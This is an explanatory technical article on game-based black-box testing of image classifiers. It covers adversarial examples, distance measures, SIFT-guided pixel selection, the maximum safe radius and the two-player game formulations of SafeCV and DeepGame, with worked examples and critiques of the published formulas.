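# Black-box testing of neural networks by game-based search over input features

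## What the test looks for and what the tester may see

Game-based black-box testing searches for small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer, without looking inside the network. The network is usually an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the winning entry of a public competition, the Nexar traffic light challenge. This network classifies photographs from a car's dashboard camera as showing a red light, a green light or no light. They changed one of the 12,544 pixels in a photograph of a red light, and the network classified the picture as green with 90% confidence.

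The test looks for an altered picture that the network misclassifies. It does this by playing a game in which one player picks a feature of the picture, such as a patch that stands out from its surroundings, and the other alters a pixel within it. A program plays the game many times, checks how the network classifies the altered pictures, and keeps the misclassified one closest to the original.

### Confidences and adversarial examples

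For an input α, a classifier computes a score for every class and normalises the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The number for class c, N(α, c), is the network's confidence in that class, and its answer N(α) is the class with the highest confidence. A clear photograph of a red light might get 0.85 for red, 0.10 for green and 0.05 for no light (invented figures). In the traffic-light error, the network's confidence was 0.9, so the other two classes had 0.10 between them and the result was not a near tie. However, the calculation does not guarantee that a network is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 0.9.

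An adversarial example is an input that is close to a correctly classified input α but that the network N puts in a different class. To define "close" exactly, the tester chooses a measure of distance and a limit d. All inputs within distance d of α form the search ball. An adversarial example of class c is any input α′ in the ball for which N(α′) = c, where c is different from N(α), the class of the original.

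That definition compares the network's answer at α′ with its answer at α and involves no human judgement. A difference is an error only if the right answer is the same at both points. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explicitly assume that a person could not tell the inputs in the region apart, so all of them have the same true class. The user has to choose a region for which this holds. If d is too large, the ball around a handwritten 4 includes pictures that really are 9s, and a change of class there is not an error.

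An untargeted test looks for an input that the network assigns to any class other than N(α), while a targeted test fixes the wrong class c in advance, for example by checking only whether a red light can be misclassified as green. Since the untargeted test accepts more classes, its nearest adversarial example is never farther away than the nearest one for a given target. If the ball contains no untargeted adversarial example, it contains no targeted one either, but a network that never misclassifies the red light as "green" within the ball can still misclassify it as "no light".

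### The size of a change

Suppose a grey picture has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One alteration raises the second pixel by 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers the third by 0.4 to 0.3, leaving the other two unchanged. Another changes all four pixels by 0.25. The usual four distances rank these alterations differently.

| Distance | What it measures | Two pixels moved, by 0.3 and 0.4 | All four pixels moved by 0.25 |
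|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two-pixel alteration is smaller than the other under L0 and L1, larger under L∞, and the same size under L2. The choice of distance therefore affects what kind of failure a search will favour. L0 and L1 lead it towards a few intense changes, and L∞ leads it towards many faint ones. Ideally, the distance would match how different two pictures look to a person. Wicker and colleagues concede that none of these measures does so properly and that there is no principled way to choose among them. They use these measures because others in the field do, and add that their method would work with other distances.

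Colour also makes the L0 distance ambiguous, because it depends on whether one counts pixels or dimensions. A colour pixel has three channel values (red, green and blue), and each is a separate input dimension, so a four-pixel colour picture has 12 dimensions and a dashboard photograph of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632. Suppose a tester changes a dark pixel with the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 to white (1, 1 and 1). The L0 distance is 1 if one counts pixels and 3 if one counts dimensions. The L1 distance is 2.5, the L2 distance about 1.45 and the L∞ distance 0.9.

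This is close to what happens in practice, since Wicker and colleagues let each move in their experiments push a pixel's values to the end of the scale. Changing one pixel this way is about as small as a change can be by L0 and can be nearly as large as possible by L∞. The change may well be visible, but a person could still easily name the colour of the light. The unit of counting also matters when comparing published figures. Wicker and colleagues quote an average L0 distance of 5.8 for a rival method on small colour pictures, but warn in a footnote that this figure counts pixels, while the others in the comparison count dimensions. In dimensions, it could be anything from 5.8 to 17.4.

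### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The March 2025 edition sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system (NIST, 2025). The same levels of knowledge apply to a tester who acts as the attacker.

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. The parameters let the attacker compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input value affects the output, and follow them towards a misclassification. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to send it inputs and read its predictions, as a customer of a cloud service can. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls in between. It might include the architecture but not the parameters,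 or the parameters but not the training data.

NIST further divides black-box attacks by what a query returns. In a score-based attack, the attacker receives the model's confidences and can tell whether a change has moved the input slightly closer to the wrong class. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final label. The game that Wicker and colleagues define can run on labels alone. A play ends when the altered picture reaches the target class or leaves the search ball, and the reward is one divided by the distance from the original. Their proofs of safety, however, use confidences.

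"Grey-box" has a narrower meaning in the literature on this method. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) use it for a tester who ranks pixels by how sensitive the network's output is to each one, then groups them into features by rank. Their black-box tester extracts features from the picture alone, with an image-processing technique that uses no classifier. Both testers query the network once the search begins. If the grey-box tester measured the sensitivities through queries alone, both testers would be black-box under NIST's definition, so the label depends more on where the features come from than on whether the weights are hidden.

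One practical reason to test without the weights is that an outside tester may never receive them. Wicker and colleagues also point out that a network's architecture and parameters can change as it learns from new data, whereas a method that needs neither can simply be run again. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says white-box attacks are useful for testing a system against the worst case.

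A black-box tester can learn about the network only by querying it. NIST names the number of queries as the main difficulty of black-box attacks, though recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. A failure found this way is as real as any other, but if the search finds none, someone with access to the weights might still find one in the same ball.

### Testing, verification and the maximum safe radius

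Testing can show that a network fails by finding one misclassified picture inside the ball, and anyone with access to the network can confirm the failure by running that picture again. Verification tries to prove that the ball contains no adversarial example, which is a claim about every picture in it. Checking them one at a time is rarely feasible. Even the grey picture of four pixels, with the usual 256 levels of brightness, has 256⁴ possible versions, or about 4.3 billion, and a dashboard photograph has 37,632 values instead of four.

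A verifier therefore needs an argument that also covers pictures nobody has tried. Some methods translate the whole network into a set of constraints for a solver to check. Others rely on a known limit to how fast the network's output can change, so if one picture is classified correctly, pictures close enough to it must be too. Network size limited these methods from the start. Wicker and colleagues reported that one leading solver-based method could handle networks with up to 300 nodes of the common ReLU type. At the time, even a small network for handwritten digits had 21,632 neurons in its first layer, by Huang and colleagues' count. Years later, NIST still gives computational complexity as the limitation of formal methods.

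The two activities meet in a single number. The maximum safe radius of an input is the distance from that input to its nearest adversarial example. For an input α, a target class c, a distance L_k and a search ball of radius d, Wu and colleagues define it as

MSR(k, d, α, c) = the minimum of ‖α − α′‖_k over all adversarial examples α′ of class c in the ball.

No adversarial example of class c exists at any distance below this radius. If the ball contains no such example, the radius is set just above d, because it is known only to exceed d.

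The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, so any adversarial example a search finds gives an upper bound on it. If a search finds one at distance 0.5, the radius is at most 0.5, but there may be another example at 0.1. The distance to the example found is the severity of the failure, and a smaller value means a worse failure. Further searching can only lower this bound. A small severity is therefore firm evidence that the network is fragile near that input, but a large one could mean either that the network is robust there or that the search was poor.

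Judging how tight an upper bound is requires a lower bound, a distance within which a proof rules out adversarial examples. Wu and colleagues computed both for an image of a handwritten 4 from the MNIST digit dataset. After a few iterations, the upper bound was 2.84 in L2 distance and the lower bound was 0.012, a ratio of more than 200. Flipping eight pixels from black to white gives a distance close to the upper bound (√8 ≈ 2.83), while changing a single pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps gives about the lower bound. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example could lie anywhere between the two bounds, and finding adversarial examples cannot remove most of that uncertainty.

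### From exhaustive search to a game

The method grew out of verification, and Huang and Kwiatkowska co-wrote the papers at every stage. Huang and colleagues used the network's code and trained weights. They divided the region around a picture into finitely many steps and searched it exhaustively, carrying the region and the permitted changes from the input into the deeper layers one layer at a time. For a given region and family of changes, their tool DLV was guaranteed to find a misclassification if one existed. Wicker and colleagues then worked without the weights. Their tool, SafeCV, takes features from the picture itself and explores the game with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of moves by random play, giving priority to moves that did well or that it has seldom tried. Within a practical time limit this produces adversarial examples, and hence upper bounds, although the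 paper also gives conditions under which a completed search would prove safety. Wu and colleagues extended the game in DeepGame, which keeps the tree search for upper bounds and adds two other algorithms for lower bounds, assuming the tester knows a limit on how fast the network's output can change. They also allowed the player who picks features to compete, steering the player who alters pixels away from a misclassification for as long as possible. The outcome of this competitive game measures what they call feature robustness, the distance needed to cause a misclassification when an opponent chooses which features may be altered.

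## Choosing image features without opening the network

A dashboard photograph has 12,544 pixels, and a search that considered all of them at every move would soon have too many combinations to explore. The game narrows the options by starting each move with the choice of a feature. A black-box tester has to find these features in the image itself.

Wicker and colleagues find image features with the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), a computer vision method from 1999 that locates distinctive points in a picture without using a neural network. SIFT is still among the most popular feature detectors, according to *SIFT feature detector and descriptor extractor*, a page in the documentation of the image-processing library scikit-image.

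### How SIFT finds keypoints

SIFT finds spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings, whether the spots are small or large. The program first makes several copies of the picture, each more blurred than the last. To blur a copy, it replaces every pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a two-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve:

G(x, y, σ) = 1/(2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²)/(2σ²))

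Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ sets the width of the blur. After making one set of blurred copies, called an octave, the program halves the picture's width and height and makes another set. Blurring removes small details first, so they appear only in the sharper copies, while most copies still show the large shapes.

The program then subtracts each copy from the next. Where the picture is evenly grey, both copies have the same value, so the difference is zero. A single white pixel (1) on a black background (0) keeps a value of about 0.16 after a blur with σ = 1 and about 0.04 after a blur with σ = 2, so the two copies differ by about 0.12 there. This is why SIFT finds many points in a detailed street scene and few or none in a clear sky.

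A point is a keypoint if its difference is larger than those of all 26 of its neighbours, or smaller than all of them. The neighbours are the eight points around it at the same level of blur, nine at the level above and nine at the level below. The program then works out where each keypoint lies in the original picture. Early versions of SIFT scaled the position back up. Later versions fit a smooth curve to the nearby values, which can place the keypoint between two pixels.

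Finally, the program records a size and a response strength for each keypoint. Wicker and colleagues describe the size as the magnitude of a gradient and the response strength as how well the keypoint persists across levels of blur. In OpenCV, the library they use, the size comes from the level of blur at which the keypoint appeared, and the response strength comes from its contrast. Either way, a large size means a broad spot and a strong response means a distinct one. SIFT also returns an orientation and a description of the surrounding pixels, but the game does not use them.

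SIFT is deterministic, so two testers with the same image and settings start from the same keypoints. It also finds many of the same keypoints after the image is shifted, rotated or rescaled. Its main drawback is speed. According to scikit-image, SIFT is about a hundred times slower than the ORB detector and unsuitable for real-time use. This matters little for testing done in advance, but it casts doubt on Wicker and colleagues' suggestion that their method could run in real time on board a vehicle.

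### From keypoints to a probability map

Keypoints alone do not touch every pixel, and an error might lie between them. Wicker and colleagues therefore spread each keypoint into a Gaussian around its location, with a width that depends on its size. They then combine the Gaussians into a map that gives every pixel some probability of selection. A keypoint's weight in the map is its response strength divided by the total for all keypoints:

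φᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)

Suppose SIFT finds three keypoints in a dashboard photograph, with responses of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. The responses total 0.10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives each keypoint an invented location and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of four pixels.

| Keypoint | Location | Response | Weight | Probability of choosing its central pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
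| A | (20, 30) | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.60% |
| B | (60, 90) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.30% |
| C | (100, 60) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10% |

If all 12,544 pixels were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.008%. The map makes the pixel at the centre of A about 75 times more likely than that, but it also makes pixels far from any keypoint very unlikely to be chosen. A pixel 20 pixels below A, and farther still from B and C, comes up about once in 45 million draws. Any pixel can be drawn in theory, but in practice a one-minute search will never try most of the plain areas unless something else leads it there.

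The width of the Gaussians is uncertain. Wicker and colleagues write that a keypoint's size is the variance of its Gaussian, but their formula uses it as the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. For a keypoint of size 4, the standard deviation is 2 by their description and 4 by their formula. With the smaller value, the central pixels in the table would be four times as likely to be chosen, and pixels in plain areas would be even less likely to be chosen.

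### A sum printed as a product

The standard way to combine weighted Gaussians into one distribution, called a Gaussian mixture, is to add them:

p(x, y) = φ₁G₁(x, y) + φ₂G₂(x, y) + … + φ_kG_k(x, y)

Wicker and colleagues call their map a Gaussian mixture, but their formula has a product sign where the sum should be. The version in the 2018 conference proceedings has the same formula.

The difference is large. Take two keypoints on a line, at positions 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 2. Their sum has one peak near 0 and another near 10, and at the midpoint it is only about a tenth as high. Their product is proportional to

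exp(−x²/8) · exp(−(x − 10)²/8) = exp(−(x − 5)²/4) · exp(−6.25)

The last factor is a constant, so the product has a single peak at 5, where there is no keypoint. If we rescale the product so that the total probability is 1, about 95% of draws fall between 2.2 and 7.8. The search would mostly sample the gap between the two features and almost never select either.

The product also makes the response strengths useless, because each weight only multiplies the whole expression by a constant, which the rescaling removes. In the three-keypoint example, the product peaks at (60, 60) whatever the responses are. This point is the unweighted average of the three locations and is 30 pixels from the nearest keypoint.

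A second problem would remain even if the product sign were a sum. Wicker and colleagues define one mixture for the horizontal coordinate and another for the vertical, and describe the two as independent. If a program draws x from one and y from the other, it can combine the column of one keypoint with the row of another. In the example, x and y come from the same keypoint with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so 54% of draws land away from any keypoint. The area around (20, 90), which combines the column of A with the row of B, receives 18% of all draws. The area around C receives 1% instead of 10%. More keypoints make this worse. With 50 equally strong keypoints in well-separated rows and columns, only 2% of draws would fall near one.

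Choosing the keypoint first avoids both problems. The program picks keypoint A, B or C according to its weight, then draws x and y from that keypoint's Gaussians, which gives exactly the weighted sum. Wicker and colleagues describe this procedure in their overview of the tree search, where one player selects a keypoint and the other uses that keypoint's two Gaussians to select a pixel. If their software worked this way, the product sign is a harmless misprint. But they also write that a player who moves at random samples the mixture as a whole, which could produce both errors.

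The documentation of a modified copy of *SafeCV* does not settle the question, because it gives no formula for combining the keypoints. The formula may be in *SafeCV 0.0.3*, a 6.4-kilobyte source archive on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The person who modified the code writes that the original contained many errors and could not run. In the modified copy, the user sets a variance for the probability map, whereas the published formula takes the width from each keypoint's size. If that one value applies to every keypoint, broad and narrow spots receive Gaussians of the same width. Another setting enlarges pictures smaller than 50 by 50 pixels before building the map, which would apply to the small digits and colour pictures in many of the published experiments.

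### Features that cover every dimension once

Wu and colleagues define features more strictly than Wicker and colleagues do. They require the features to partition the input, so that every dimension belongs to exactly one feature. The overlapping Gaussians around SIFT keypoints do not meet this condition.

Full coverage matters because Wu and colleagues want to prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. Their proof requires the game to be able to reach every grid input, meaning every input obtained by changing dimensions in whole steps of a fixed size. Suppose a picture has four pixels, and the features include only the first three. A change of 0.1 to the fourth pixel might cause a misclassification, while the nearest misclassification from changing only the other three is 0.5 away. The game could search every available move and still return 0.5 as the smallest distance,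 which would lead to a false claim that the picture is safe below 0.5.

Keeping features disjoint matters most in the competitive game. If a fragile pixel belonged to both "sky" and "cat", restricting changes to either feature would leave that pixel available, so the result would be little help in determining whether the sky or the cat was fragile. When the players cooperate, overlap would waste search time, because the search could reach the same altered picture through different features, but the answer would still be correct.

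Using SIFT in this stricter game therefore requires a rule that assigns each pixel to one keypoint. Wu and colleagues say they compute a partition from the SIFT features and refer to the earlier paper for details, but that paper describes only the overlapping map. An obvious rule would give each pixel to the keypoint whose weighted Gaussian is highest there.

One of the two alternatives illustrated is to use superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels formed by K-means clustering on colour. The clustering starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the most similar centre, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each pixel ends up in exactly one group, so the superpixels automatically form a partition. Forming them requires no access to the network, so they suit a black-box test.

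The other option is grey-box saliency, which ranks pixels by how sensitive the network's output is to each one. The most sensitive pixels form one feature, the next most sensitive form another, and so on. Pixels in the same feature therefore need not be next to each other.

| Method | What puts pixels in the same feature | Queries before the search | Forms a partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | nearness to a keypoint | none | only with an added rule |
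| Superpixels | similar colour | none | yes |
| Grey-box saliency | similar effect on the network's output | many | yes |

Measuring sensitivity can take many queries. Even at one query per dimension, a dashboard photograph would need 37,632 queries before the game began, far above NIST's figure of under 1,000 for a typical recent attack. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels would need only 784. SIFT and superpixels avoid these queries, but they provide no information about the network being tested.

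Wu and colleagues show the three methods side by side on a photograph and a handwritten digit, but do not run the same search with each to see which finds closer errors. Their comparison with other tools does not isolate the effect of the features either. In that comparison, DeepGame used grey-box features and a different search algorithm from SafeCV's, so either could explain a difference in their scores.

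### Whether networks fail where people look

Wicker and colleagues give two reasons for using SIFT. They argue that its keypoints mark what stands out to a person, and call it a reasonable proxy for human perception. They also hypothesize that changes at those keypoints are especially likely to mislead a network, reasoning that any visual system that misclassifies an object must have been affected by the picture's structure and composition.

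The link with human vision has some theoretical support. In *Saliency, Scale and Information*, Rahman and Bruce propose a measure of how much each part of a picture stands out and relate it to the detection of interest points, the family of techniques that includes SIFT. Their measure was competitive with the best methods of its time at predicting where people look, but this does not establish that strong SIFT responses coincide with human attention. SIFT responds to contrast anywhere in the picture, so leaves and brickwork in a street scene can produce many keypoints even if a driver would look at the traffic light.

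The link between human attention and network errors is harder to defend. A network could rely on textures or faint patterns that people overlook, and its weak points would then lie outside the areas people notice. Wicker and colleagues accept that it is unwise to assume that all networks detect the same features as SIFT. They treat the SIFT map as a first guess, and the search changes the weights according to how the network responds.

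One of their illustrations shows why a fixed map would not be enough. They altered a photograph to make a network classify it as a crane, a fountain, a castle or a bell, using a single round of play for each. The crane took 572 pixel changes and the castle 2,553. The search also weighted the keypoints differently for each target, although Wicker and colleagues describe the differences as subtle. SIFT produces the same initial map whatever the target, so the search has to use the network's responses to determine which keypoints matter for each one.

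Wu and colleagues found similar evidence in two pictures. They used grey-box saliency to divide a small colour picture of a ship into ten features. In each of the three most sensitive features, changing one dimension was enough to make the network misclassify the picture. In a picture of a speed-limit sign, changing one pixel was enough in each of the five most sensitive features, while at least one other feature yielded no misclassification in the search. Sensitivity therefore predicted fragility in these two pictures, as expected, since both describe how the network's output responds to changes. The ship's most sensitive features also resembled its outline, which slightly supports the link with human vision, but one picture cannot show how often sensitivity and human vision coincide.

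### Random pixels as a baseline

How useful SIFT is also depends on how well a search does without it. In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) picked pixels at random and changed them strongly. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone can make the network misclassify the picture. For low-resolution pictures, a few random trials were often enough to cause an error. For high-resolution pictures, they changed a random set of about 50 pixels at once. Their random method uses no image features and needs only the network's final label.

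However, some of the altered pixels had values outside the permitted range, such as a brightness above pure white. An ordinary image file cannot store such values, so these errors may not be possible in practice. Wicker and colleagues keep every change within the range. In four examples from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their search changed between 113 and 287 pixels. This is more than 50, but the networks and the permitted changes were different, so the comparison does not show that SIFT is worse than chance.

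Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan then replaced random choice with a greedy local search. In each round, the search tries changes to a small set of pixels, keeps those that most reduce the network's confidence in the right class, and moves on to nearby pixels. It caused errors with smaller changes than random choice did, and on ImageNet it altered only about 0.5% of the pixels on average. Although it used only the network's outputs and no model of human vision, it tended to choose the pixels that a white-box analysis of gradients would rank as most influential.

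The success of random changes also makes it harder to credit SIFT for errors that a guided search finds quickly. If one pixel in 20 is critical, random choice will find one after 20 tries on average, so a search guided by SIFT could succeed quickly even if the keypoints were no help. Good features would show a clearer advantage on a robust network, where critical pixels are rare or an error requires several changes together.

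Neither founding paper reports an experiment that isolates the effect of SIFT. Wicker and colleagues state that their search would still learn which areas matter if it started from random weights, only more slowly, but they give no measurements of the difference. They also compare SafeCV with a white-box method that selects pixels by their influence on the network, and describe the results as competitive. But the white-box method makes its changes greedily, while SafeCV plays the game many times and keeps the best result, so a good score could be due to the repeated search as much as to the features.

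A direct test would vary only the initial map and keep the search, pictures, permitted changes and number of queries the same. One run would use the SIFT keypoints, a second would make all pixels equally likely, and a third would keep the keypoints' sizes and weights but move them to random locations. The third run is necessary because any map with a few peaks concentrates the changes in small areas, which might help to mislead a network wherever those areas are. If the moved keypoints led to misclassified images as quickly as the real ones did, and those images were as close to the original, SIFT's choice of locations would have contributed nothing.

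## Setting up the search as a two-player game

Once the tester has a set of features, they need a procedure for trying out changes. Wicker and colleagues write this procedure as a game in which two players take turns. Player I picks a feature, then player II picks pixels within it and raises or lowers their values. One program plays both sides, and the network only classifies the pictures that the game produces.

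### States, moves and endings

A play starts from the original picture. On player I's turn, the state of the game is the picture with all the changes made so far. Once player I picks a feature, the state is that picture together with the feature. Player II then chooses a set of pixels and whether to increase or decrease their values. The program adds or subtracts a fixed amount τ in every channel of those pixels, keeping the values within the allowed range. Player I then takes the next turn with the new picture.

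The play ends when the network puts the picture in the target class or when the picture leaves the search ball. In an untargeted test, any wrong class ends it. Suppose the ball allows changes to 10 pixels, and the tester wants to know whether the network can mistake a red light for a green one. Player I picks a keypoint on the lamp and player II turns a pixel there white, but the class stays red, so they continue. If the class changes to green after the third white pixel, the play ends with an adversarial example at distance 3. If it is still red after the eleventh, the picture has left the ball and the play ends without an adversarial example.

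The formal definition has two gaps. First, it lets player II choose any pixels in the picture, regardless of the feature player I picked, so on a literal reading player I's choice has no effect. The overview of the tree search avoids this by having player II draw the pixel from the Gaussian around the chosen keypoint. Second, the definition allows plays that never end, although Wicker and colleagues state that every play reaches a stopping point. Player II can raise and lower one pixel's value forever without leaving the ball or changing the class. A tester can prevent this by capping the number of moves or forbidding a return to an earlier picture.

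Wu and colleagues' extended game has stricter rules. Its features form a partition, and player II may change only one dimension of the chosen feature per turn, by one step of size τ. With steps of 0.1, turning a dark pixel with the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 white takes 25 turns. It took one turn in Wicker and colleagues' experiments because each move pushed a whole pixel to the end of the scale.

In *Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems*, a student project at Oxford, Zhang (2022) restates these rules and points out a small error. Wu and colleagues describe a change by giving each dimension a natural number of steps, which could only raise its value. The rest of their definition also needs negative numbers, so Zhang allows any integer.

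### Rewards

In the original game, the reward for a finished play is one divided by the distance between its last picture and the original picture. The reward for an unfinished play is the average of the rewards it can still lead to, weighted by the probability of each move. Player I tries to maximize the reward by finding a misclassified picture as close to the original as possible.

A play that leaves the ball without a misclassification also earns a reward of 1 divided by its distance. If the ball allows 10 pixels, a misclassification at distance 2 earns 0.5 and one at distance 10 earns 0.1, while a play that leaves the ball at distance 11 earns about 0.09. Any misclassification inside the ball therefore earns more than any play that leaves it, but the difference is small near the edge.

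Wu and colleagues use the distance as the reward, so a player looking for a near failure tries to make it small. If the outcome of each move is certain, the two rewards rank the moves in the same order, but they can disagree when chance is involved. Suppose one move always leads to a failure at distance 2, and another leads to a failure at distance 1 or 4 with equal probability. The certain move has an average distance of 2 and the gamble 2.5, so the certain move is better in the extended game. Under the original reward, the certain move earns 0.5 and the gamble averages 0.625, so the gamble is better. The original reward arguably suits a tester who plays many times and keeps only the closest failure, since the gamble will soon produce one at distance 1.

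### Helper, opponent or chance

In the original game, player I always looks for the nearest failure, while player II can have one of three roles. It can be a cooperator, which also tries to make the reward large, or an adversary, which tries to make it small. In the third role, which Wicker and colleagues call nature, it picks pixels at random according to the saliency map and randomly chooses whether to raise or lower their values.

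The game can be played through by hand on a picture of four pixels, all black at the start. The left feature contains pixels p and q, and the right feature contains r and s. Each turn makes one black pixel in the chosen feature white, and the ball includes every version of the picture. The network, invented for this example, misclassifies the picture if p is white or if r and s are both white.

If player II cooperates, player I picks the left feature, player II whitens p, and the play ends at distance 1. An adversarial player II whitens q instead. Player I then picks the left feature again, and player II has to whiten p, the only black pixel left there, so the play ends at distance 2. Player I could not have forced an earlier failure, because each feature contains a pixel that is harmless on the first turn. If player II picks at random, player I still does best by picking the left feature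 each time, and the play ends at distance 1 or 2 with equal probability.

The results for the cooperator and the adversary are the two ends of what Wicker and colleagues call the severity interval, which runs from 1 to 2 in the four-pixel picture. They state that the result for random play lies inside it. The lower end is the distance to the nearest failure the game can reach. A small upper end would mean that player I can force a misclassification by choosing features alone, even when player II changes the least harmful pixels in them. The upper end is harder to use, however, because most features in a real photograph contain many harmless pixels, and an adversary could use its turns on those until the picture left the ball.

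The interval also depends on both players playing as well as possible. Wicker and colleagues define its ends by the adversarial examples that their program returns when it stops. If the program is stopped early, it may have played badly on either side, and the "lower" end could come out above the "upper" one. Their experiments do not test this, because player II cooperates throughout, with random play only inside the search. They report no measured severity interval for any network.

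### Making the feature player an opponent

Wu and colleagues instead made player I the possible opponent. In their game, player II always looks for the nearest failure, while player I either cooperates or competes. When player I cooperates, the game is a search for the maximum safe radius, and when player I competes, the outcome measures feature robustness.

In the four-pixel picture, if player I is competing, it avoids the left feature because player II would whiten p at once. It picks the right feature instead, and player II whitens r. On the next turn, player II can cause a misclassification by whitening p if player I picks the left feature, or s if it picks the right, so the play ends at distance 2.

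| Game | Reward | Player I pushes it | Player II pushes it | Distance of the failure in the four-pixel picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, cooperator | 1/distance | up | up | 1 |
| Original, adversary | 1/distance | up | down | 2 |
| Original, nature | 1/distance | up | neither way | 1 or 2 |
| Extended, cooperative | distance | down | down | 1 |
| Extended, competitive | distance | up | down | 2 |

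The adversary and the competing player I reach the same distance here by coincidence. Suppose another network misclassifies the picture only if p and q are both white, or r and s are both white. In the original game, player I beats the adversary by picking the left feature twice, and the failure occurs at distance 2. In the extended game, the competing player I picks the left feature first and then the right. The two white pixels are in different features and don't cause a misclassification, so player II needs a third white pixel, and the failure occurs at distance 3.

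Player I gained that extra pixel by switching features. If it had been forced to stay with one feature for the whole play, player II would have whitened both pixels there and caused a failure at distance 2. Being allowed to switch never hurts a competing player I, because it can always keep the same feature, so feature robustness is at least as large with switching as without it.

### Reading a feature robustness result

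Wu and colleagues illustrate feature robustness with the simpler variant, in which player I picks one feature and all changes stay inside it. Distance is the number of changed pixels. The smallest distance that causes a misclassification is 2 for the whole image and 3, 4, 3 and 5 for its four features separately. The maximum safe radius is therefore 2. A competing player I picks the fourth feature because misclassification there requires the most changed pixels, so the feature robustness is 5.

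The nearest failure must combine one pixel from each of two features, because no single feature fails with fewer than three changes. A tester who examined one feature at a time would miss it. The example also shows why feature robustness is never smaller than the maximum safe radius. A failure inside one feature is also a failure of the whole picture, so it cannot be closer than the picture's nearest failure.

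What the value of 5 means for safety depends on the radius d of the search ball and on how many pixels an attacker may change.

With d = 4, the search does not extend far enough to find the failure in the fourth feature. The game returns a value just above 4, which means the picture has a robust feature. An attacker who can alter only that feature cannot cause a misclassification within the ball.

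With d = 10 and a budget of 7, restricting the attacker to any one of the four features does not prevent failure, because even the strongest feature fails after five changes.

With d = 10 and a budget of 4, altering any of the first three features can still cause a misclassification within the budget, but altering the fourth cannot. Wu and colleagues call this case controllable, meaning that someone who decides which feature the attacker may alter can prevent a misclassification. The protection is the same as with d = 4, but the tester now knows that one more changed pixel would remove it.

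None of these verdicts guarantees that a picture is safe from an attacker who can alter all the features at once. Such an attacker needs to change only two pixels. A camera faces the same risk if dirt or glare can affect any part of its lens, so the maximum safe radius is the relevant measure for it.

### What the game framing adds

When both players want the same thing, the game is a single minimisation in two parts. Zhang writes out the quantity that the extended game looks for when its players cooperate. In simplified form it is

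min over sets of features · min over dimensions in those features · min over step counts of ‖α − α′‖

where α is the original, α′ is the picture that results from these choices, and only adversarial examples of the target class inside the ball count. The smallest of several minima is just the smallest value overall. If every dimension belongs to a feature, one player who could alter any dimension directly would therefore get the same answer. It is the distance to the nearest adversarial example reachable in whole steps of size τ, which may be farther away than the nearest one of all.

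Splitting the picture into features can still affect how quickly a program finds that answer, although it does not reduce the number of possible pictures. A handwritten digit of 784 pixels divided into ten features still has 784 pixels to change. Any speedup has to come from applying what the program learns about one pixel to others in the same feature. If whitening one pixel at the edge of the digit nearly causes a failure, the program can raise its estimate of the whole feature and try neighbouring pixels sooner. This helps if the pixels most likely to cause failures lie close together in the chosen features, and wastes time if they do not.

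The two roles also match the two steps of drawing a pixel from the SIFT map, first choosing a keypoint and then a pixel near it. Wicker and colleagues could have described the same procedure as a search with a two-stage sampling rule. Describing it as a game makes it easy to borrow tree search, which researchers had already developed for board games, but gives no more information about the network than the sampling rule would.

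The competitive game has a different motive, which is that some parts of a picture matter more than others. Wu (2020) argues this in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Kwiatkowska. One example is a traffic sign meaning "go right or straight", with a yellow circle drawn around it. A driver ignores everything outside the circle, so changes there should not affect a network's output either. Ideally, the network would recognise the sign even with a laughing emoji pasted inside the circle. Wu reports, however, that some well-trained networks treated background pixels as more important than the object in the middle of the picture.

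This is a good reason to measure robustness feature by feature, but a weaker reason to play the competitive game. The game returns only the distance for the strongest feature, which is 5 in the four-feature example. A tester cannot tell from that number whether the feature is the sign or the sky. The full list of distances (3, 4, 3, 5) is more useful, and a tester can get it by running a separate minimisation for each feature. The largest of the four is the feature robustness in the simpler variant, so no opponent is needed.

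Only the version with switching needs to be treated as a two-player game, because player I's best choice there depends on what player II has already changed, so a single minimisation cannot solve it. It is less clear what practical situation this version represents. Someone might well shield part of a road sign from tampering, but it is hard to picture a defender who changes which part is exposed after every altered pixel.

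### Simple strategies and a very large tree

A strategy can depend on every move so far and can include random choices. Wicker and colleagues state, without proof, that in all three versions of their game player I can do as well as possible with a fixed rule that assigns one feature to each picture.

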